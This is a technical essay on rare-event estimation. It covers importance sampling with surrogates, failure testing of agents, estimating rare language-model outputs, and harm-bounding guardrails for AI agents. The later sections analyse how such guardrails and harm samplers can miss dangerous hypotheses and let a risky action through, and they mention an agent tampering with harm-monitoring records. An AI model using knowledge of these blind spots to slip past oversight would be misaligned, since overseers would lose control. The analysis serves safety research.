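g_π(x) = π(x) f(x)/p_π.

This is the zero-variance distribution with π in place of the failure test I. Substituting it into the importance-sampling formula gives

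p = ∫ I(x) (f(x)/g_π(x)) g_π(x) dx

= p_π ∫ (I(x)/π(x)) g_π(x) dx.

The true failure probability is therefore p_π multiplied by a correction factor

C = E[I(X)/π(X)], with X drawn from g_π.

If the surrogate is perfect, π equals I and C is 1. If it predicts too many failures, many draws contribute zero and C falls below 1. If it underestimates the chance of failure, some real failures have a small π and therefore large ratios, so C can rise above 1.

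The identity holds for any surrogate, provided that π is positive wherever failure is possible. A Gaussian process meets this condition in principle, because its predicted probability is never exactly zero at an untested point. A surrogate that outputs only yes or no does not meet the condition. C is then the fraction of predicted failures that are real, and p_π C is the probability of the failures that the surrogate correctly predicts. The correction removes the false alarms but leaves out the missed failures, so it can only underestimate the failure probability.

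Estimating p_π takes no true evaluations, though it can take millions of calls to the surrogate. Estimating C takes one true evaluation per draw, on top of those used for training.

For P(X > 4), suppose the surrogate estimates the threshold as 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so π(x) = Φ((x − 4.1)/0.2). Then p_π = 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 8% too low, and the correction factor C is 1.09. The squared relative error of one draw is about 0.63, so 63 true evaluations give C to within 10%, compared with the 450 needed with the normal centred at 4. Treating 4.1 as the exact threshold would make the probability 35% too low, however many samples were drawn.

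Dubourg and colleagues tested the method on a metal plate with eight holes, whose stiffness depends on 20 random inputs. They spent 1,000 runs of the true model on training and 250 on the correction. The surrogate-based probability was 2.85 × 10⁻⁵ and the correction factor was 0.412. Their final estimate was 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 10%. The product of the first two numbers is 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, so one of the three figures must be slightly off. Subset simulation with 25,000 runs gave 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 15%. The surrogate's own estimate was about twice the corrected one, although Dubourg and colleagues call the surrogate rather accurate.

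A longer paper on the method, *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2011), points out that the estimates of p_π and C are independent because they come from separate samples. Their squared relative errors therefore nearly add when both are small, so errors of 5% and 10% combine to about 11%.

The correction factor does not protect against a failure region that the surrogate has missed entirely. The system from the last section fails above 4 or below −4.04. If the surrogate gives π = 1 above 4 and one in a million everywhere else, the true correction factor is 1.79. But draws from g_π land in the lower region only about once in 1.2 million true evaluations, so a run of 250 gives a correction factor of about 0.97 with a standard error of 1%, and the final estimate is 46% too low. The estimator is still unbiased, but as before, that is no help in practice.

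### Training the surrogate near the failure boundary

Surrogate errors matter most near the boundary between safe and failed outcomes, in the regions where samples actually fall. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, choose training points there. Their method, published in May, is a version of the smoothed cross-entropy method in which a neural network predicts the safety margin. One round goes as follows:

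1. The current sampler produces several thousand candidates.
2. A greedy rule picks a few dozen of them, one at a time. It prefers candidates whose predicted margin is close to zero and that are unlike the points already tested.
3. The true model evaluates only these points, and the network trains on the results.
4. The network's predictions define the soft failure test to which the next sampler is fitted.

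In the final estimate, only the network classifies the samples. Its errors can therefore make the estimate worse in two ways, by changing where samples are drawn and by misclassifying outcomes. Gao and Karniadakis prove a theorem about each.

The theorem about the sampler compares the next sampler with the one that the true margin would have produced. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the predicted margin over draws from the current sampler, and let τ set how gradual the soft test is. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two samplers give to any event, is at most

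K e/(z τ),

where z is the average of the soft test under f, and K depends on the weights and the family of samplers. The soft test has a slope of at most 0.4/τ, so an error in the margin changes the test by at most 0.4/τ times as much. Normalising the distribution then divides the change by z. As the test sharpens, τ shrinks and the same surrogate error can move the sampler further.

This result is useful because e measures the error where the current sampler draws, so the surrogate need not be accurate everywhere. But the bound is very loose. As the test hardens, z falls towards the failure probability. For P(X > 4), with draws from the normal centred at 4, the bound is then about 75 million times e/τ, even if the fitting step adds no error. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if e is below about 10⁻⁸ τ. The theorem also assumes that fitting samplers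 to two similar targets gives two similar samplers.

The theorem about the final estimate splits its average error into two parts:

E|p̂ − p| ≤ K′ e^(2b/(b+2)) + (p_s/√N) √χ².

The first part is the bias from misclassification. An outcome can be misclassified only if the surrogate's error is at least as large as the true margin. So either the margin is small or the error is large, and bounding the probability of each gives the exponent. The fraction of samples with a margin below t must shrink at least as fast as t^b, so a larger b means fewer samples near the boundary. With b = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so making the surrogate 1,000 times more accurate reduces the bias bound by a factor of 100.

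The second part is ordinary sampling error and falls as N grows. The chi-squared divergence in it is measured from the surrogate's own zero-variance distribution, so it can be small even when the surrogate's failure set is wrong. A missed failure region affects the bound through K′, which is proportional to the largest weight. If samples come from the normal centred at 4 and failures lie above 4 or below −4.04, the largest weight is at least 31 billion.

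Gao and Karniadakis compared their greedy rule with picking the same kind of training points at random. The errors below are for the average estimate over 50 runs, with the number of true evaluations per run in brackets.

| Problem | Reference probability | Greedy refinement | Random refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure modes, 2 inputs | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% (190) | 38.7% (210) |
| Diffusion, 100 inputs | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9% (220) | 22.2% (220) |
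| Nonlinear heat equation, 100 inputs | 5.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% (220) | 62.9% (290) |
| Heat conduction, 100 inputs | 7.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8% (220) | 42.5% (220) |

Every estimate from random refinement was too low. On the four-mode problem, its estimates varied by about 24% from run to run, so the standard error of the average over 50 runs is about 2% of the true probability. The 38.7% error is therefore almost entirely bias. The same adaptive sampler had an error of 0.8% on this problem when it used the true model to test for failure, and it needed about 11,000 evaluations. On the diffusion problem, an older method that fits one Gaussian process to the whole input space stopped after 220 evaluations and gave an estimate of zero.

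The reported evaluation counts understate what a single run needs, because all 50 runs shared one initial training set and the average divides that set's evaluations among them. A single run would need about 220 evaluations for the four-mode problem and about 720 for each of the others. In 100 dimensions, the true-model sampler therefore needs about 6 times as many evaluations as a single run, rather than the 19 times implied by the average. Gao and Karniadakis also set the number of components in the sampler to the number of dominant failure modes, which they knew beforehand. The tests show that the greedy rule refines the boundaries of known modes well, but they don't show how often it would find an unexpected one.

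### Adding a correction instead of multiplying by one

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, correct the surrogate's estimate by addition. Let Î(x) be the surrogate's yes-or-no judgement, and let w be the weight for a mixture of all the samplers used so far. Then

p = E[Î(X) w(X)] + E[(I(X) − Î(X)) w(X)].

The first average requires no true evaluations, so a very large sample can make it precise. The second requires them, but most of its terms are zero if the surrogate is right about most outcomes. Unlike the correction factor with a yes-or-no surrogate, this sum can count failures the surrogate missed as well as remove false alarms.

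Renganathan and Booth's method, KDE-AIS, uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate and builds the sampler from its predicted failure probability raised to the power 0.97, which spreads the samples out slightly. It also mixes in nominal draws, whose share falls towards zero slowly enough that their total number grows without limit, so the sampler eventually explores the whole space. Renganathan and Booth prove that the sampler converges to the zero-variance distribution.

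The correction as they define it is zero, because they fit the surrogate to all the true evaluations made so far and then compute the correction from the same evaluations. A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces its training data exactly, so Î agrees with I at every one of these points. This leaves only the surrogate's own estimate, with whatever bias it has, so their claim that the estimator is unbiased does not hold for this procedure. Comparing each new batch of true evaluations with the surrogate as it stood before that batch would avoid the problem.

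The estimates were nevertheless good in their tests, which suggests that the surrogates were accurate. On a two-input function with four separate failure regions, the five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 evaluations. For one threshold, the estimate settled near the true value of 0.002 after about 100 evaluations, and for another, it settled near the true value of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ after about 200. For a shaft under bending and twisting, with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, the method needed fewer than 100 evaluations. Renganathan and Booth note that both the Gaussian process and their way of building the sampler scale poorly to many inputs.

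As in a defensive mixture, the nominal draws are a weak safeguard against very improbable failure regions, despite what the convergence proof suggests. In the two-input test, the nominal distribution is uniform, so a few dozen draws cover the space fairly well. In other problems, the draws can help only if the safety margin already changes noticeably as the inputs approach a failure region.

### Learning from weaker agents

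AI systems often have no graded safety margin, because a test may show only whether the system failed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addressed this case for agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and another controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell. The humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000. Learning to predict its falls from its own record would therefore have taken more episodes than training it.

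Uesato and colleagues instead learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail much more often and whose failures were already recorded during training. A neural network predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. This works only if the earlier versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right, because multiplying all its predictions by a constant leaves the sampler unchanged.

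The tester can choose the starting conditions but not the random events that follow. Even the best sampler therefore has some variance. If V(x) is the probability of failure from start x, the second moment of one term in the estimate is

∫ V(x) f(x)²/g(x) dx,

which is smallest when g(x) is proportional to f(x) √V(x). A start that fails 1% of the time should have its probability raised a tenth as much as one that always fails, not a hundredth as much.

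The method draws a start from the nominal distribution and accepts it with probability √V̂(x), where V̂ is the surrogate's prediction. The real agent then runs from each accepted start, and its actual outcome enters the estimate with the appropriate weight. With V̂ in place of √V̂, this would be the correction-factor estimator of Dubourg and colleagues. Both methods apply the true test to every sample, and errors in the surrogate add variance but no bias, as long as V̂ is positive wherever failure is possible.

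| Task | Agent | Ordinary testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median episodes) | Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence (episodes) | Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. Finding a failure takes only one bad start, but the estimate has to include all the common ways of failing in the right proportions.

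Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler must have covered all the failures, since missing any would have made the variance very large. They could check this because they had also run 20 million ordinary episodes of the humanoid and 5 million of the car. Without those ordinary runs, a small observed variance would be no evidence of good coverage. As a precaution, they suggest running ordinary tests in parallel and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as ordinary testing alone.

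Later work on autonomous systems includes Deep-PrAE and samplers by Delecki and colleagues that depend on the system's state during a run, not just its starting state. Since 2024, researchers have also applied rare-event methods to language models.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model that answers billions of queries will eventually produce outputs too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a simple version of this problem. The model reads a random input and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The rare event is that one chosen token gets the highest score.

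Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe and reuse the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. It has eight distributions of input text and small models with one, two or four layers. The chosen tokens have true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton measured by running the models on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs. Even in a sample this large, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times, so its measured probability has a relative error of nearly 50%.

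Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. The first, used in their methods ITGIS and MHIS, applies importance sampling to the input text. These methods search for inputs that make the chosen token likely, run the real model on them and reweight the results. The second approach works with activations, the lists of numbers inside the network. Its main method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each of n recorded activations into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder to produce n² artificial activations. QLD assumes the two pieces are independent, but its data preparation guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate is biased, and increasing n doesn't correct the bias.

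On two of the models, the average loss was 2.2 and 3.2 for ITGIS, 3.3 and 3.2 for MHIS, and 3.8 and 4.9 for QLD. Guessing the same constant for every token scored 6.5 and 6.9. These losses look like squared errors in the natural logarithm, because a constant guess would score about 7 if the probabilities were spread evenly over the four orders of magnitude. If so, a loss of 2.2 means a typical error of a factor of 4.4, and a loss of 3.8 means a factor of 7.

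In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu criticised Wu and Hilton's scoring, which adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Wu and Hilton made the adjustment partly because some estimates were zero, where their loss functions were undefined. Without it, ITGIS and MHIS often estimate zero for the rarest tokens because they find no input that produces them. QLD's estimates are never zero, but they are too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

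Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. It ranks samples by the chosen token's score minus the highest score of any other token, which measures how close each sample is to the event. The method computes tokens from activations exactly, so it uses the true failure test. However, it approximates the nominal distribution of activations with a fitted heavy-tailed distribution. An error in the fit biases the estimate just as a wrong failure test would, because the nominal distribution helps define the probability being estimated. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to errors in the fitted distribution's tails.

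The best method depended on how the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, one of Wu and Hilton's measures, an estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. QLD did better by this measure because it tends to overestimate. When errors in both directions counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. They conclude that someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures may prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate.

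In related work, Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how the risk of a rare behaviour grows from a small test set to deployment scale. Dorman and colleagues (2026) run Markov chains over whole completions, the texts a model writes in response to a prompt, and sample from tilted distributions. Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities for networks with random weights without sampling, and their method can outperform Monte Carlo even on rare events.

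Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the answers by their probability under the original. The altered model only guides the sampling, so a badly chosen alteration makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The method still needs a separate way to judge whether an answer is harmful, and errors in that judgement do bias the estimate.

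## Sampling hypotheses by plausibility and predicted harm

All of these methods start from one nominal distribution, even if they only approximate it. But often several hypotheses about how a system works fit the data about equally well and disagree about how dangerous the system is. A sampler can then draw hypotheses instead of outcomes. The rare and important draws are hypotheses that are improbable but predict great harm.

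The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, gives a practical reason for doing this. Safety tests check only some cases, so an AI that passes them may still be dangerous. He suggests adding a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability of harm from each action the AI proposes and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

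Suppose an AI agent in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and three hypotheses fit the sensor data.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Worn seal | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| Blocked pipe | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The average predicted harm is the sum of the last column, 1.17%. A guardrail that blocks actions only when this average is above 5% would let the agent open the valve, even though opening it would almost certainly cause a disaster if the pipe is blocked.

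If a guardrail could average over every hypothesis, anyone who finds a 1.17% risk too high could lower the threshold. But a real guardrail would have far too many hypotheses to list, so it would have to average over a sample. With 100 draws from the posterior, there is a 37% chance that none is the blocked pipe, in which case the average is about 0.27%.

### The cautious hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can let the others outvote the expert who is right. Listening only to the most pessimistic expert would be safe, but some pessimists have theories that the data make very implausible. The paper therefore weights each prediction of harm by the plausibility of the theory behind it.

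Write θ for a hypothesis, D for the data, P(θ | D) for the posterior and h(θ) for the probability of harm that θ predicts for the proposed action. The cautious hypothesis θ̃ is the one that maximises

P(θ | D) h(θ).

In the example, this is the hypothesis that the pipe is blocked. The guardrail then compares the harm that this hypothesis predicts, 90%, with its threshold and blocks the action.

The first guarantee is for independent observations from a fixed distribution. If the hypotheses are countable and all different, and the true hypothesis θ* has a positive prior probability, then θ* eventually becomes the most probable hypothesis and stays so. From then on,

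P(θ* | D) h(θ̃) ≥ P(θ̃ | D) h(θ̃) ≥ P(θ* | D) h(θ*).

The first step holds because θ* is at least as probable as θ̃, and the second because θ̃ maximises the product. Dividing by P(θ* | D) gives h(θ*) ≤ h(θ̃), so the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious hypothesis predicts.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and nobody can tell from the data whether θ* has become the most probable hypothesis. Once it has, one could also use the most probable hypothesis and get the harm exactly right. The cautious hypothesis is useful because the proof only requires θ* to be at least as probable as θ̃, which is a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. In the example, if the pipe is blocked, the bound already holds even though the true hypothesis has a posterior of 1%.

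It can still fail early on. If the blocked pipe had a posterior of 0.1%, its product would be 0.0009 and the worn seal would become the cautious hypothesis. The guardrail would then use a harm of 2% and allow the action. More data would correct this. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true hypothesis over its rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. With a divergence of 0.01, a true hypothesis that starts 90 times less probable than its rival needs about 450 observations to become equally probable. Hypotheses that differ only in what they predict for rare situations have very small divergences.

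### Bounds for dependent data

An agent's observations are not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results that allow any dependence. The true hypothesis may then never come to dominate, but its posterior is unlikely to collapse. If the data come from θ*, the reciprocal of its posterior never increases on average. A standard inequality for such processes, due to Jean Ville, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

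P(θ* | D) ≥ δ P(θ*) at all times,

where P(θ*) is the prior. The paper explains this with a share price. If a share had a greater than 5% chance of rising twentyfold, you could make money on average by buying it and waiting for that. Since the reciprocal of the posterior offers no average profit, it has at most a 5% chance of ever rising that much.

One bound follows immediately. The true hypothesis's product is at most the largest product, so

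h(θ*) ≤ max P(θ | D) h(θ) / (δ P(θ*)).

This bound is often useless. In the valve example, the largest product is 0.009. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 10% and we want 95% confidence, we divide by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and get an upper bound of 1.8 on the probability of harm, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The better bound is the highest harm predicted by any hypothesis in a plausible set. With hypotheses ranked from highest to lowest posterior, the set includes each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. Every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is therefore included. If α is less than δ P(θ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set includes the true hypothesis and the true harm is no higher than the bound. In the valve example, α = 0.004 keeps all three hypotheses and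 gives a bound of 90%, while α = 0.05 excludes the blocked-pipe hypothesis and gives a bound of 2%.

All of these results assume a positive prior for the true hypothesis, and the dependent-data bounds also require somebody to choose α without knowing how large that prior is. The paper shows what can happen when that prior is zero, using an example in which the only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. The log odds between the two hypotheses then follow a random walk, so the posterior probability of each comes close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. A guardrail built on such a posterior could keep switching between allowing and blocking the same action.

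For independent data, the posterior at least concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this divergence compares predictions of observations, and a hypothesis can predict observations well and still be badly wrong about harm.

The data may also fail to distinguish two hypotheses about harm. One might be that harm has occurred, and the other only that the monitoring system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, they make identical predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its prior value. With a small enough α, the plausible set is very likely to contain both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

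### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has a known list of ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten binary digits determines which features count toward the reward. The reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is the number of these features that the arm has. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a hypothesis with the same prior probability, and there are few enough to compute the posterior exactly.

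If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the arms the agent wants most are also the most dangerous. An episode has at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several levels of acceptable harm:

- one that uses the cautious hypothesis, although its assumption of independent data is false here;
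- one that uses the highest harm in the plausible set, for various values of α;
- one that uses the average harm under the posterior;
- one that cheats by using the true hypothesis.

With the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died when the level of acceptable harm was low enough. At 10% it died often, as expected, since an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, dies 93% of the time. With the averaging guardrail, the agent never died at low levels. At higher levels it died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

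The guardrail based on the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. The guardrail based on the cautious hypothesis was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

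The cautious guardrails therefore improved safety mostly by giving up reward, and the experiment doesn't show that either one is better than averaging with a stricter threshold. The theory also requires a very small α here, because each hypothesis has a prior of only 1/1,024. For 95% confidence, α must be below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without explosions, the bound held much more often at large α than the theorem guarantees, but most of the cases where it held involved fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

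### The product as a zero-variance distribution

Bengio and colleagues don't discuss rare-event simulation, but the connection follows directly from the definitions. The average predicted harm is

m = Σ P(θ | D) h(θ).

This is the average of a non-negative quantity, h, under a nominal distribution, the posterior. Its zero-variance distribution is therefore

g*(θ) = P(θ | D) h(θ)/m.

The normalising constant m is the average harm. It is the same for every θ, so the hypothesis that maximises the product is the mode of g*. By Bayes' rule, g* is also the posterior after learning that the action causes harm. If someone reported that opening the valve had ended in disaster, the probability of the blocked pipe would rise from 1% to 77%, with 15% for the worn seal and 8% for no fault.

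The cautious hypothesis is the mode of g*, and a mode can be a poor guide to where most of the probability lies. Suppose the pipe could be blocked in any of 100 places, and we treat each as a separate hypothesis with a posterior of 0.01%. The average harm is still 1.17%, and g* still gives the blocked pipe 77% in total. But each blockage now has a product of only 0.00009, so the cautious hypothesis is the worn seal, and the guardrail allows the action. Splitting one hypothesis into many has changed the guardrail's decision, although nothing about the plant has changed. About three in four draws from g* would still be blocked pipes, which is a reason to sample from the product rather than only maximise it.

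### Training a sampler on the product

To sample from g*, a guardrail must quickly search a huge space of hypotheses for each new action. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, which trains a neural network in advance so that it can draw good samples with little computation when an action comes up. They cite existing work that does this for posteriors over causal structures. To find a cautious hypothesis, they suggest sampling at a low temperature, which means raising the target to a power above 1 so that samples concentrate where it is highest. In the valve example, squaring the product raises the blocked pipe's share from 77% to 95%.

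Generative flow networks, which Emmanuel Bengio and others introduced in 2021, are one kind of amortized sampler. They build an object in steps, for example by adding one causal link at a time to a hypothesis. Each finished object has a reward R(θ), and the aim is to produce objects with probability proportional to reward. For the harm-weighted target, the reward would be

R(θ) = P(θ) P(D | θ) h(θ),

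the prior times the likelihood times the predicted harm. All three can be computed for a single hypothesis without knowing any normalising constant.

The network learns a forward probability for each step that extends a partial hypothesis, and a number Z. There is also a backward probability for each step that takes one apart, which is needed because several routes can lead to the same hypothesis. Trajectory balance, a training method that Nikolay Malkin and others proposed in 2022, asks for the following equality along every complete route:

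Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R(θ) × (product of backward probabilities).

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If it is zero on all routes, the sampler is exact. To see this, add up the equation over all routes to one hypothesis. The backward products sum to 1, since every way of taking θ apart leads back to the start. The forward products sum to the probability that the sampler produces θ. Hence

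Z × (probability of producing θ) = R(θ),

and summing over all hypotheses shows that Z is the total reward.

With the reward above, Z is P(D) × m, because the unnormalised posterior includes an extra factor P(D), the overall probability of the data. A second sampler, trained on prior times likelihood alone, would learn P(D), and dividing Z by P(D) would give the average harm, m. If the guardrail only has to rank several actions, it can skip the second sampler, since P(D) is the same for all of them.

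The valve hypotheses give a small example, using the normalised posterior so that Z = m. The sampler first chooses whether there is a fault and, if there is, chooses between a worn seal and a blocked pipe. The flow through a partial hypothesis is the total reward of all the complete hypotheses that can be built from it. The flow through "fault" is 0.0018 + 0.0090 = 0.0108, and the flow through the start is 0.0117. The sampler chooses each step with probability proportional to its flow, so it chooses "fault" with probability 0.0108/0.0117, or 92%, and then "blocked pipe" with probability 0.0090/0.0108, or 83%. The probability of sampling "blocked pipe" is the product of these, 77%.

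The flow plays the same role as the value function V in step-by-step importance sampling. When each partial hypothesis can be reached by only one route, the flow through s equals the posterior probability of s times V(s), the average harm of the hypotheses that complete it. The probability of "fault" is 10% and its average harm is 10.8%, so its flow is again 0.0108. Choosing each step in proportion to flow therefore gives the rule p(y′ | y) V(y′)/V(y), and the learned flow at the start is V(y₀), the average harm over all hypotheses. Training the network is an attempt to learn V when it can't be solved for.

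Stephen Zhao and others applied a related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, to language models in 2024. It extends many partial samples in parallel and, after each step, copies the promising ones and drops the others, much as multilevel splitting does. A learned "twist" function scores how promising each sample is, and the best twist is again the value function. The method's estimate of the normalising constant is unbiased for any positive twist, unlike the learned Z of a flow network, but this helps little if all the copies miss the important region.

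### What the learned constant leaves out

Trajectory balance constrains Z only through the routes that training has visited. Suppose training covers "no fault" and "worn seal" but never reaches "blocked pipe". The loss on the visited routes is zero whenever

Z = 0.0027/(1 − u),

where 0.0027 is the total reward visited and u is the probability that the sampler gives to everything else. If the training routes come from the sampler itself, u has to be small, or the sampler would soon have produced a blocked pipe. So Z settles near 0.0027, less than a quarter of the true 0.0117, with no loss left to reduce.

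Checking with fresh draws doesn't help. The trained sampler produces "no fault" a third of the time and "worn seal" two thirds of the time, so the weighted terms are 0.0009 divided by 1/3 and 0.0018 divided by 2/3, both of which equal 0.0027. Because the terms are all equal, as they would be under the zero-variance distribution, the computed standard error is zero.

Trajectory balance can train on routes that don't come from the sampler itself, such as routes from a more random version of it, from a Markov chain, or from a list of dangerous hypotheses that engineers have written down. If the sampler gives the blocked pipe a probability of one in a million, a single visit produces a loss of about 226, and further training on that route raises its probability. But somebody or something has to supply that route, and a hypothesis that no training route reaches doesn't affect the loss.

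### Tilting by harm instead

A designer could also use the exponentially tilted target P(θ | D) exp(β h(θ)). The product P(θ | D) h(θ) is itself an exponential tilt, with log h as the score and β = 1, but using h as the score weights hypotheses differently.

The product gives no probability to a hypothesis that predicts zero harm, while the tilt keeps every hypothesis that the posterior allows. Multiplying all harm scores by ten leaves the product target unchanged but makes the tilt ten times as strong. Adding a constant to every score changes the product but not the tilt. The product's normalising constant is the average harm, while the tilt's is the average of exp(β h), whose slope at β = 0 is the average harm.

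The tilt also has no fixed limit on how far it can raise a hypothesis above its posterior. When h is a probability, the product can raise a hypothesis to at most 1/m times its posterior, or 85 times in the valve example. If that example also included a far-fetched hypothesis with a posterior of one in a billion that predicted certain harm, the product would give it less than one draw in ten million. The tilt would draw it more often than the blocked pipe once β exceeded about 161.

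The next table compares samplers for the three original hypotheses. The last column assumes exact weights.

| Sampler | Share on blocked pipe | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it | Draws for a 10% error in average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1% | 299 | 5,800 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 2.4% | 123 | 2,400 |
| Tilt, β = 5 | 47% | 5 | 72 |
| Tilt, β = 10 | 98.8% | 1 | 1,800 |
| Product | 77% | 3 | 1 |

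The strongest tilt is best at finding the blocked pipe but poor at estimating the average harm. It draws the worn seal about once in 750 attempts, although that hypothesis accounts for 15% of the average.

### Finding a dangerous hypothesis and estimating average harm

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, June 2026) treats discovery as a separate goal from estimation. Cohen measures success by the number of draws until the sampler first produces a member of the rare set. Many samplers do well by this measure, and among these Cohen prefers the ones whose discoveries are least surprising under the nominal distribution.

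His example uses sequences of n binary digits, each 1 with probability 0.8. A sequence belongs to the rare set if at most 60% of its digits are ones, or if between 97% and 99% are. One sampler draws ones with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.99. Each finds a rare sequence in about two draws, while the number of draws needed with the nominal distribution grows exponentially in n.

A single sequence with 99% ones is far more probable than a single sequence with 60% ones, so Cohen's criterion favours the second sampler. But there are far more sequences with 60% ones, and together they account for most of the rare set's probability. With 5,000 draws, the first sampler estimated that probability almost exactly. The second hardly ever produced a sequence from the larger group, so its estimate covered only the smaller one. The exponents imply that the shortfall roughly doubles with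 every 27 extra digits.

The least surprising member of a rare set, like the cautious hypothesis, is the mode of the zero-variance distribution. Most of the probability can lie in many outcomes that are each less likely than the mode, so Cohen's second sampler fails at estimation for the same reason that the cautious hypothesis fails when the blocked pipe is split into 100 variants.

A guardrail may need only one dangerous hypothesis to block an action. It can check how plausible that hypothesis is, without knowing how the sampler found it, by multiplying its prior by its likelihood and comparing the result with those of the best hypotheses known so far. By this comparison, the blocked pipe is 1/90 as probable as no fault. Deciding whether a hypothesis belongs in the plausible set also requires adding up these products for all the hypotheses ranked above it. Missing some of them can only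 make the set larger, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

Approving an action is harder, because a failed search may only mean that the sampler never drew the harmful hypotheses. An estimate of the average harm can miss them too, and it also needs correct weights. Even with perfect coverage, a plain average over draws from a harm-weighted sampler would badly overestimate the harm. In the valve example, the average of h over draws from g* is about 70%, while the true average harm is 1.17%.

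### The 2026 design

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, published a fuller design in July. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. It is trained to match the plain posterior, with no weighting by harm. A second network, the Explainer, is an amortized sampler that proposes sets of statements relevant to a question, such as possible causes. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are, and the system can average its answer over several sets. As in a search, one component proposes candidates and another evaluates them. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the system as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

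Harm affects which questions the Predictor trains on, because the design requires a minimum share of them to concern safety. In importance sampling terms, this changes how often training samples a question but not the target, so the correct answer to each question is still the posterior probability. Training the Predictor on posterior times harm would violate the design's requirement that the posterior be the unique optimum. A harm-weighted Explainer might be compatible with that requirement if the system corrected for the weighting.

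The guardrail in this design blocks an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount. This rule is more sensitive to small risks than a fixed limit of 5%. If the risk with the valve closed is 0.1%, opening the valve raises the log odds by about 2.5, so a limit of 2 would block the action. But if the Explainer never proposes the blocked-pipe hypothesis and the Predictor's average omits it, the increase is only 1.0 and the action goes ahead.

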